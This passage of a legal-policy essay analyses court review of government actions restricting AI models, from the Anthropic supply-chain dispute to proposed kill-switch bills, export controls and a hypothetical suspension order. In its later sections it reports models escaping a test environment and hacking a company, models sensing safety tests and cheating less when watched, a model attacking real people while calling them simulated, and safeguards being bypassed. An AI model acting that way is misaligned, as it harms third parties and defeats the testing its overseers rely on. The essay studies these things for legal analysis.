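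Judge Henderson dissented on this point alone. She read "manipulate" in light of the nearby terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, the statute therefore did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

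The text partly supports each side. Congress wrote "any person" in section 4713 where it had written "an adversary" in section 3252, and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. If every item already required malice, the word would be redundant. But on the majority's reading, the definition excludes very few suppliers. It would cover a company whose word processor stops working when the licence expires, because that company has also designed its product to deny a function. The only real limits left are the findings that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough.

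Lin had an easier text to interpret. "Adversary" and "subvert" suggest covert attacks, and the department's own 2012 instructions said the threat came from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms.

### What the evidence had to show

Katsas did defer on the facts, saying that courts owe "more deference" on questions involving "assessments of national security". Unlike frontier-of-science deference, this depends less on technical knowledge than on the executive branch's responsibility for defence. The same three judges had taken a similar approach in April, when they refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the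 military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Applying that deference, the majority found "ample support" for the exclusion. Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The disagreement over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

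Lin considered much of the same evidence and gave it little weight. The refusals in her record occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An executive had asked a question about the overseas operation, but the government identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection.

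Michael mainly feared that Anthropic would switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the department's systems, and the government offered nothing to contradict it. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Lin replied that the department tests each new model and decides when to install it, and that the record contained no explanation of why those tests were inadequate. Katsas took the opposite view, reasoning that the department could not keep using systems "trapped in amber" and so would always depend on new models that Anthropic had shaped.

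The definitions explain much of this disagreement. Lin was looking for a danger of secret sabotage, which testing is a sensible way to guard against. Under Katsas's reading, an openly declared restriction is enough, and testing would only confirm that the restriction exists.

Still, the majority's evidence was mostly about what Anthropic builds into the model, while the dispute was over two prohibitions in the contract that Anthropic refused to drop. Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used Claude. The department could reasonably worry that a company with such firm views would train later versions of Claude to follow them, especially since Anthropic says it trains Claude on values as well as specific rules. But that is a prediction about a supplier's future conduct, and it could support the finding only if the court deferred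 a good deal to the department.

Two of the judges in the majority had also raised AI's unpredictability at the oral argument in May. Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a problem for a military buyer, but it applies to every supplier of such models. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Lin concluded that only the department's lack of trust in Anthropic set it apart.

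### Milder measures and advance notice

Both statutes required Hegseth to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Lin found that he had only recited those words. Nothing in the record discussed an alternative, and his letters to Congress omitted the discussion that section 3252 requires. The department had also broken its own regulations, which required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, when it took the assessment from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

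Katsas found it enough that Hegseth had preferred "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by every contractor. That reason would be weak in ordinary risk regulation. A court struck down most of EPA's asbestos ban because the agency had neglected milder measures. The asbestos statute was stricter, but deference on national security probably explains much of the difference between the two outcomes.

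The courts also disagreed about the department's decision to act before hearing from Anthropic. Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March, more than two weeks after the determination. It responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change the determination. The D.C. Circuit held that any error in skipping advance notice was therefore harmless, and that the need to act quickly justified hearing the company later. Lin found no such urgency. She held that the department had violated due process, because Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about remote access if he had asked.

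Lin's reasoning seems better suited to technical findings. An early reply from the company is most useful when the agency has misunderstood the product, and an agency that has publicly announced its conclusion has a strong incentive not to admit a mistake.

### Whether the stated reason was the real one

In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the census case, the Supreme Court sent a decision back because the agency's stated reason was contrived. Lawyers call such a reason a pretext. Pretext is a separate defect from weak evidence, since an agency can give a well-supported reason that had nothing to do with its decision.

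Lin applied that case to the designation. Hegseth announced the result on Friday 27 February, and Michael's memorandum justifying it was dated the following Monday. The government relied on *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed an agency to start with a preferred answer. Lin replied that the agency in *Biden* had spent six weeks reconsidering, and that the record here contained no supply-chain concern about Anthropic from before the announcement.

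The government's other conduct was also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use a law for companies essential to national defence. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. Michael's email was not in the administrative record, but Lin admitted it because courts may look beyond the record when there are signs of bad faith. She said she would have reached the same result without it.

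She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memorandum listed the company's statements to the press among the things that had raised its "risk level".

The D.C. Circuit looked at nearly the same events and found no retaliation. Katsas noted, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding and that the department had still expanded its business with the company. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Hegseth's announcement mocked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", but Katsas thought its substance was the demand for unrestricted access.

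The judges differed partly because they assigned the burden of proof differently. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway, while Katsas required Anthropic to prove that the speech had caused the exclusion. Besides the formal designation, Lin was also reviewing the President's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, which the government admitted had no basis in any statute.

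The timing can't settle the matter, because Anthropic refused the term and criticized the department in the same public statement. Katsas explains convincingly why the department stopped wanting Claude, but he is less convincing on why it called the company a security risk instead of changing suppliers, which Amodei had offered to help it do. The department answered that ordinary procurement rules would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Lin pointed out that this reason did not appear in Michael's memorandum.

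Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a fair reason not to buy Claude, and Lin agreed that the department may choose its own suppliers.

### A risk finding without an estimate

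Nobody in either case estimated how likely Claude was to fail or refuse during an operation. Hegseth called the risk "significant", and neither statute required him to say more. The D.C. Circuit's decision resembles *Ethyl* in this respect, but in *Ethyl* EPA had experiments and blood surveys that outsiders could criticize, while the department had only a short memorandum and a few incidents.

The danger was also unusual. The department feared that restrictions Anthropic had adopted for safety would make Claude do too little when soldiers depended on it. The department did not find that the model was too capable or that it might cause a catastrophe. The issue was a supplier's reliability. Lives could depend on it, but the judges never had to weigh a small chance of an enormous harm.

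The government was also acting as a customer. The section 4713 exclusion keeps Claude out of the department's systems and its contractors' work for it, but Anthropic can still sell to everyone else. An agency trying to ban a model from the market could cite Katsas for deference on national security, and perhaps for the idea that a model's trained behaviour can create risk. His acceptance of a "clean break" would help it much less, because a buyer can change suppliers for reasons that would not justify banning a product.

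### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as still open in mid-November.

The government had appealed to the Ninth Circuit in April against the preliminary injunction Lin issued in March. Both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. There seems to be no public report of an appeal against her final judgment of August. For now the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's order that contractors stop dealing with Anthropic altogether.

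## Which laws and courts would govern an AI catastrophe finding

The Defense Department was acting as a customer when it excluded Claude. As of early December 2026, no federal statute appears to let an official find that an AI model poses a catastrophic risk and order its developer to withdraw it from all users. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework by July, which left AI to state laws and general-purpose statutes.

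President Trump's executive order of 2 June asks companies to let the government test their models' cyber capabilities, with access up to 30 days before wider release. A news article reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu describes the testing as voluntary. The tests could produce a finding about what a model can do, but no legal consequence would follow from it, so a court would probably have no final agency action to review.

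### Three bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Two bipartisan House bills followed in July 2026. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act*, and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan sponsored the *FRONTIER Act*.

| Bill | Who decides | What triggers a restriction | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
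| Risk Evaluation Act | Secretary of Energy | The developer fails to take part in government testing | No clause, so the APA's defaults apply |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A determination that a "covered incident has occurred" | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days; no standard given |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A finding that a model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" | Federal district court in Washington, under the arbitrary-and-capricious test |

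The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would require developers to join the testing program and hand over code, training data and other materials on request. Nobody could deploy a system "unless that person is in compliance" with those requirements, and the penalty is at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department would collect data on how likely each system is to escape control or help an adversary, and report the risks to the developer. But a company that complied could release its model even if the results were alarming, so a court hearing a penalty case would decide only whether the company had complied. The bill leaves any power to act on the danger to later legislation, for which the Secretary must send Congress a plan within 360 days.

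The Kill Switch Act allows a shutdown only after a covered incident. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and a "loss-of-control scenario" in which a system pursues a goal its developer did not intend. A finding that one of these has occurred concerns past events, so it avoids much of the deep uncertainty that EPA faced over lead. But the shutdown power could not be used against a model that nobody had yet seen misbehave.

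Even past events can raise hard legal questions. The definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Roll Call reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment during an internal evaluation and hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that this happened during structured testing. The department could answer that testing ended when the models got out, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment". Under *Loper Bright*, a court would have to interpret the wording without deferring to the department.

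### The FRONTIER Act's trigger

Of the three bills, only the FRONTIER Act would let an official make a risk finding like the one EPA made about lead. It defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime; or evading control.

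The definition looks precautionary because the Secretary has to find only a risk, not a probable disaster. It doesn't require a stated probability of catastrophic harm or specify how large a "material" risk must be. Wright left the same gap in *Ethyl*.

"Imminent" is harder to interpret. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the catastrophe could be years away. A developer would reply that this makes "imminent" almost meaningless, since any model on sale with a material chance of causing disaster already presents a risk. Both readings are reasonable, and the bill, unlike the Clean Air Act with EPA, doesn't leave the choice to the Secretary's judgment.

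Elsewhere, the bill would require very large developers to hire a licensed private organization to check that each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given "the probability and magnitude" of both. This test resembles Wright's trade-off between probability and severity, but also counts benefits. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary's power to issue an emergency order depends only on the risk, so a developer could not defeat the finding by showing that its model is very useful. The developer could still argue that the order was unreasonable because the Secretary ignored what would be lost by stopping the model.

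### When a court could step in

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary determination, and could skip advance notice if the danger left no time for it. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. That standard seems easier to meet than the Benzene plurality's requirement that a significant risk be more likely than not. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request, and the provisional order would lapse seven days after that. A developer that asked on the day it received the order could be free of it in 37 days, unless a final order replaced it.

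No court could review the provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, most objections would never reach a judge. A final order would need a written finding that states its factual basis, and would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. The district court could set aside a final order that was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law", which is the APA's wording.

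The bill makes a narrow exception for constitutional claims. It preserves claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A company that thought the Secretary was punishing it for its public statements, as Anthropic argued about Hegseth, would be making a different claim. A judge might hear that claim anyway, because courts usually require very clear language before they conclude that Congress has barred them from hearing a constitutional claim.

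None of these proposals appears to have become law. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote in September, but House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting past the election. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

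### Export controls

A Commerce Department order has already led Anthropic to take two AI models off the market, without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026 the department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to DW. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find and exploit security flaws. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls later that month, after Anthropic agreed to conditions.

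The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security, the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which Commerce can privately "inform" a company by letter that it needs a licence. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

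According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, the order fit poorly with the provisions Commerce cited. One regulation concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The letter also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic might also qualify for an exception for published software, according to the essay.

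These would be good arguments under ordinary judicial review, but Congress has mostly ruled out such review. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under the export statute from sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of Title 5. Those sections include the APA's rulemaking procedures and its whole chapter on judicial review. The only exceptions concern the procedure for imposing penalties. A company therefore cannot ask a court to set the order aside as arbitrary or to check it against an administrative record.

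The company can still bring two kinds of challenge. It can argue that the order violates the Constitution. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, though the government may sometimes restrict it. The company can also argue that the official acted *ultra vires*, or wholly outside the power Congress gave. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), the Ninth Circuit said that courts could hear both kinds of claim despite a similar exemption in an earlier export law.

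An *ultra vires* claim is very hard to win. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), a dispute over a licence to store nuclear waste, the Supreme Court called such a claim "a Hail Mary pass". A challenger must generally show that the agency went entirely beyond its powers and broke a specific prohibition, so showing that an order fits poorly with the regulation it cites may not be enough.

The exemption also complicates the use of *Loper Bright*, because Roberts based that decision on section 706, which does not apply here. Commerce could argue that the older rules on deference still govern export controls. That argument would probably fail, since Roberts also relied on the long tradition of judges interpreting the law for themselves, but the question is open.

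Export controls are still an odd tool for preventing a catastrophe, because they restrict only foreigners' access. They led to a complete shutdown of the models only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that could verify nationality might have gone on serving Americans. The FRONTIER Act would end this use of export controls, since the Act would be the exclusive means for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could try to avoid that clause by giving a different reason, such as foreign espionage. The developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

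### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put defence contracts ahead of other orders and allocate materials and services. Its exemption from the APA, in section 4559 of the U.S. Code, is narrower than its reputation suggests. The exemption covers only regulations, and only exempts them from sections 551 through 559, which cover procedure. It does not include sections 701 through 706, which cover judicial review. Until 1992 the Act excluded nearly all "functions" under it from the APA, but Congress replaced that exclusion with the present wording. The current text and this history are strong evidence that courts can review a Secretary's order under the Act for arbitrariness.

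However, the President is not an "agency", so an order the President personally signed would not be subject to that review. The courts would then hear only constitutional and *ultra vires* claims.

The larger obstacle is that the Act is mainly a way to obtain things the military needs, which is how Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic. None of its core powers depends on a finding that a product is dangerous. An official might still try to stop a model by allocating its computing power to someone else, but a court could see a nationwide AI shutdown as a major question that Congress never clearly addressed.

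### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on catastrophic AI risk, but none appears to give an official the job of deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous to release. Developers mostly assess themselves:

| Law | Who assesses the risk | What officials do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer, using thresholds it sets and publishes | Receive incident reports and summaries of risk assessments; sue over violations |
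| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer, under its own published framework | Register developers, receive incident reports, seek fines |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | The developer, with annual outside audits from 2028 | Oversee compliance |

New York came closest to a legal test of whether a model is too dangerous to release. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but later amendments removed the ban. Even under the original bill, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state's attorney general would have had to prove a violation in court. Judges do not give an attorney general who brings a lawsuit the deference they might give an agency's finding.

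These laws may not last in their present form. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three as targets of the FRONTIER Act's clause overriding state law on catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports.

If a state did authorize an agency to make a risk finding, *Loper Bright* would not control the review. It interprets the federal APA, which applies only to federal agencies, and state courts apply their own law:

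- **California** courts ask whether a general rule is arbitrary or lacks evidence. They interpret statutes independently, but under *Yamaha* (1998) they give an agency's reading whatever weight its expertise and consistency deserve, much like *Skidmore*.
- **New York** courts ask whether a decision was "arbitrary and capricious", or had substantial evidence behind it if the agency held a required hearing. They may still defer to an agency's reading of a technical term, but not on a question of pure statutory interpretation.
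- **Illinois** courts usually uphold factual findings unless they are against the "manifest weight of the evidence", and overturn an agency's application of law to fact only if it is "clearly erroneous".

The Supreme Court left open in *Loper Bright* whether courts should defer to agencies on mixed questions of law and fact, but Illinois has answered that question. An Illinois agency that found a model "unreasonably dangerous" would know in advance that courts would give some deference to how it applied that phrase.

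### Designation in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can already designate a general-purpose model as one with "systemic risk", a power that no American official has. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities required for designation if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Developers can try to rebut the presumption.

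Designation depends largely on a finding about the model's capabilities. The criteria include computing power, test results and the number of users, and the Commission does not have to estimate the chance of a disaster. Once a model is designated, its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Designation does not ban the model, but the Commission has a separate power to require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

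A developer could challenge the designation in the EU's General Court. When a decision involves complex scientific assessments, that court normally looks for a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion. The leading example is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The EU's scientific committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the concern.

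The court upheld the ban under the precautionary principle, which lets EU institutions act without full proof of a risk. But it held that they may not act on "mere conjecture" and that the available scientific data must adequately support the risk. An institution that rejects its scientists' advice must also give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. *Ethyl* similarly bars "wild guesses". The main difference is that an American agency needs a precautionary statute, whereas in the EU the principle comes from the treaties and general law. The principle would help the Commission defend a designation based on worrying tests, but not one based only on a scenario that nobody had tested.

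### What Loper Bright means for AI rules

When the Supreme Court heard *Loper Bright* in January 2024, Justice Kagan used a hypothetical AI law as an example. She said Congress could hardly see a week ahead on AI, so it would have to leave gaps in the law, and she doubted it would want judges to fill them. After the decision, many commentators on AI policy predicted that agencies would struggle to apply old statutes to AI, and that Congress would have to write more detailed laws or delegate more explicitly.

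The prediction about old statutes seems right. The Harvard essay's objections to the Anthropic order show how easily an AI restriction can exceed the authority granted by a provision written for another purpose. Outside export law, a court would not defer to the agency's interpretation of the statute.

Courts still defer to agencies' technical judgment after *Loper Bright*, as *Huntsman* and *Seven County* show, though some accounts claim otherwise. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court would decide for itself what "evading control" means. But if the Secretary found that a model had copied itself to an outside server and could do so again, the court would ask only whether the evidence and reasoning were good enough.

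Congress can also delegate the definitions, and the three bills differ sharply on this:

- The Kill Switch Act would tell Homeland Security to update its definitions of the companies and technology it covers every year. This is the kind of express delegation that *Loper Bright* accepts.
- The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department propose a new definition of an advanced system, but Congress would have to enact it.
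- The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce raise its computing threshold but not lower it.

If developers learn to build equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, a dangerous model could fall below the limit of 10²⁶ operations. Commerce would then have no power under the Act to restrict it, however strong the evidence of danger.

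## A worked example of an order suspending an AI model

No court has reviewed an order that takes an AI model off the market because it might cause a catastrophe, but one could soon have to. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The June order against Anthropic didn't count because the company had already released the models.

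Suppose Congress lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend any AI model that "may reasonably be anticipated to present an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm". The statute defines catastrophic harm as an event that kills at least a million people in the United States. It has no clause on judicial review, so the APA's usual tests apply. The Secretary sends a developer the evidence against its model, M, and waits 30 days for a reply. The Secretary then suspends M for a year, and the developer sues.

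The result depends heavily on the administrative record. In Record A, the Secretary relies on a capability finding. Government testers removed M's safeguards and had it attack two simulated computer networks. It took over the first in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. The testers also found that M gave skilled teams significant help with biological weapons, but nobody estimated the chance of a disaster.

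These results are close to real ones. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview achieved the same two scores in May, in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. No model had completed the second simulation before. Anthropic concluded that its later model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors" with chemical and biological weapons. It judged the model to be below its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

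In Record B, the Secretary relies on a catastrophe-risk estimate. The department asked a panel of experts how likely it was that AI systems as capable as M would kill a million Americans in a single event within five years. The median answer was 1%, and nobody tested M itself.

### Whether the Secretary has the power

The developer would probably first argue that suspending a leading AI model raises a major question. That argument is weak here because Congress wrote the provision for AI models and gave the Secretary the power to suspend them, so the department is not claiming a new power under an old law. The argument would be much stronger if the Secretary used the finding on M to suspend every large model, or to close the data centres that run them. A court would have reasoned the same way before June 2024, because the Supreme Court had already developed the major questions doctrine.

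The developer might also argue that "unreasonable risk" is so vague that Congress has unconstitutionally given away its power to make law. Courts ask only whether the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. In 2001 the Supreme Court upheld EPA's power to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health", a phrase not much more precise than "unreasonable risk". The chemical companies made a similar argument against the Clean Air Act, but *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Garcia, 2024) held that they had forfeited it by not raising it with EPA first, as that Act requires. To be safe, M's developer should include the argument in its reply to the Secretary.

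### What "present" and "unreasonable" cover

The phrase "may reasonably be anticipated" comes from the Clean Air Act. Courts usually assume that when Congress borrows a phrase they have already interpreted, it borrows the interpretation too. The Secretary could therefore act on an unproven risk, both under Chevron and now that it has been overruled.

"Present" is harder to interpret. The developer will say that M presents no risk by itself, because a terrorist would have to use it and the version on sale refuses to help. Anthropic, for example, has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, as the D.C. Circuit noted in September. Its Fable 5 model also has software that detects requests about hacking and passes them to a less capable model. The testers in Record A had removed M's safeguards, so the court must decide whether the statute covers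 only the model as sold or also the model without them.

Before June 2024, a court could have accepted either answer from the Secretary, but judges must now choose for themselves. The change matters only if they prefer the developer's answer. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) says that Chevron made a practical difference only when a court disagreed with a reasonable agency reading.

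The Secretary probably has the better reading. The risks one can reasonably anticipate include someone stealing M or getting around its safeguards, as Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's. But how likely that is would be a question of fact, and Record A has no evidence on it because the testers never tried to break the safeguards.

The Secretary can probably decide how large a risk is "unreasonable", within limits. According to Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, *Loper Bright* left several questions unresolved, including how courts should police such delegations. The developer will try to have the judges decide the issue themselves by arguing about how to measure the risk.

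### Two ways to measure the same risk

Taken at face value, the estimate in Record B is a 1% chance of an event that kills a million people, or 10,000 expected deaths. Divided among about 340 million Americans, that adds about 29 in a million to each person's chance of dying. That is less than a third of the 100 in a million that EPA usually accepts for the neighbours of a chemical plant.

Both figures are correct. EPA's limit protects the few people who bear most of a danger. In *Huntsman*, the most exposed neighbours faced a cancer risk of about 400 in a million, which would mean four expected cancers if 10,000 people faced it. An AI catastrophe could threaten everyone in the country, so it can have 2,500 times as many expected victims and still pose a smaller risk to each person.

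The choice of measure determines how likely a million-death event has to be before the Secretary can act:

| Measure | Expected deaths at the limit | Chance of a million-death event needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 expected deaths, the figure used earlier to illustrate Wright's formula in *Ethyl* | 100 | 0.01% |
| A risk of 100 in a million per person, EPA's usual limit | 34,000 | 3.4% |
| A risk of 1 in 1,000 per person, Stevens's upper marker in *Benzene* | 340,000 | 34% |
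| Catastrophe more likely than not | More than 500,000 | More than 50% |

With an estimate of 1%, the Secretary wins on the first measure and loses on the other three. Neither EPA's limit nor Stevens's marker binds the Secretary of Commerce, but the developer would cite both.

Under Chevron, a court would probably have let the Secretary choose between total deaths and individual risk. The developer can now argue that judges should make this choice, because it determines what kind of risk the statute covers. That seems right, but it doesn't help the developer much, because the statute defines catastrophic harm by the number of people killed. The developer would have a better case under a statute that protected "any person" from unreasonable risk.

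Even on the developer's measure, the result depends on the period covered. EPA's limit covers a 70-year lifetime, while the 1% covers five years. If the danger continued at the same rate for 70 years, the chance of at least one such event would be about 13%, and the individual risk would be about 390 in a million. The Secretary would have to justify assuming a constant rate, since AI and the defences against it both change quickly.

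### What the tests in Record A can prove

A court would examine the evidence in either record much as it would have before June 2024. The challengers in *Huntsman* argued that the end of Chevron helped them, but they still lost (King 2024, *DC Circuit rebuffs bid to block EPA chemical emissions crackdown*).

Ten attempts is a small sample, so with six successes, M's true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. But the Secretary needs to show only that M can take over such a network, and one success is enough for that. The developer could still argue that real networks are better defended than simulated ones.

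A harder objection is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that a Singapore laboratory found this problem in several Chinese models, so it isn't limited to American ones. A model that suspects it is being tested might hide an ability, but it can't fake a successful attack. The objection therefore casts more doubt on low scores than on high ones, and it casts little doubt on M's two scores.

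Tests of how a model chooses to behave can be wrong in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes giving Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The experiment was quick and tentative, but it suggests that a test can make a model look better than it is.

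OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate a lot, raising or lowering it depending on whether the description was correct.

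The Secretary may not know the direction of the error. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (M. Cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, but gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

If the Secretary relied on M's misconduct in tests, a court would expect an answer to this objection. EPA lost the smelter-waste case because it kept using a test that it admitted was a poor model. The Secretary's best answer comes from an investigation of Mythos 5, which tried to attack real people during a British government test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently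 attacked in situations where it said, when the investigators asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such conduct as important evidence even when a model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

The largest gap in Record A is between what M can do and what will happen. Somebody would have to try to kill a huge number of people, M would have to make the difference between failure and success, and the attack would have to kill a million. If the Secretary put those chances at 20%, 10% and 5% over five years, the combined risk would be 0.1%, or 1,000 expected deaths, but each figure would be a guess. In *Ethyl*, the court let EPA make a qualitative judgment about a similar chain, and the Secretary could do the same by explaining the evidence for each link.

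The biological evidence would help more than the hacking scores, because it is easier to see how a pandemic could kill a million people, so the developer would attack it hardest. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's biological and chemical assessment of Mythos 5.1, suggests the likely objections. It calls for new tests, more evaluations run by people and independent risk assessments. After *Ohio v. EPA*, the Secretary would have to answer such comments explicitly. If the answers were good, an order based on Record A would probably survive.

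### Whose 1% is it?

With Record B, a court would want to know how the Secretary chose the experts, because different groups give very different answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, debate and forecast threats to humanity. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports these median forecasts about AI:

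| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap | Implied risk per person, in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35-fold | 350 and 10 |
| The same by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6-fold | 12,000 and 2,130 |
| AI causes human extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200-fold | 200 and 1 |
| The same by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8-fold | 30,000 and 3,800 |

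The last column assumes that exactly 10% of people die in the first two rows, so it understates the risk there.

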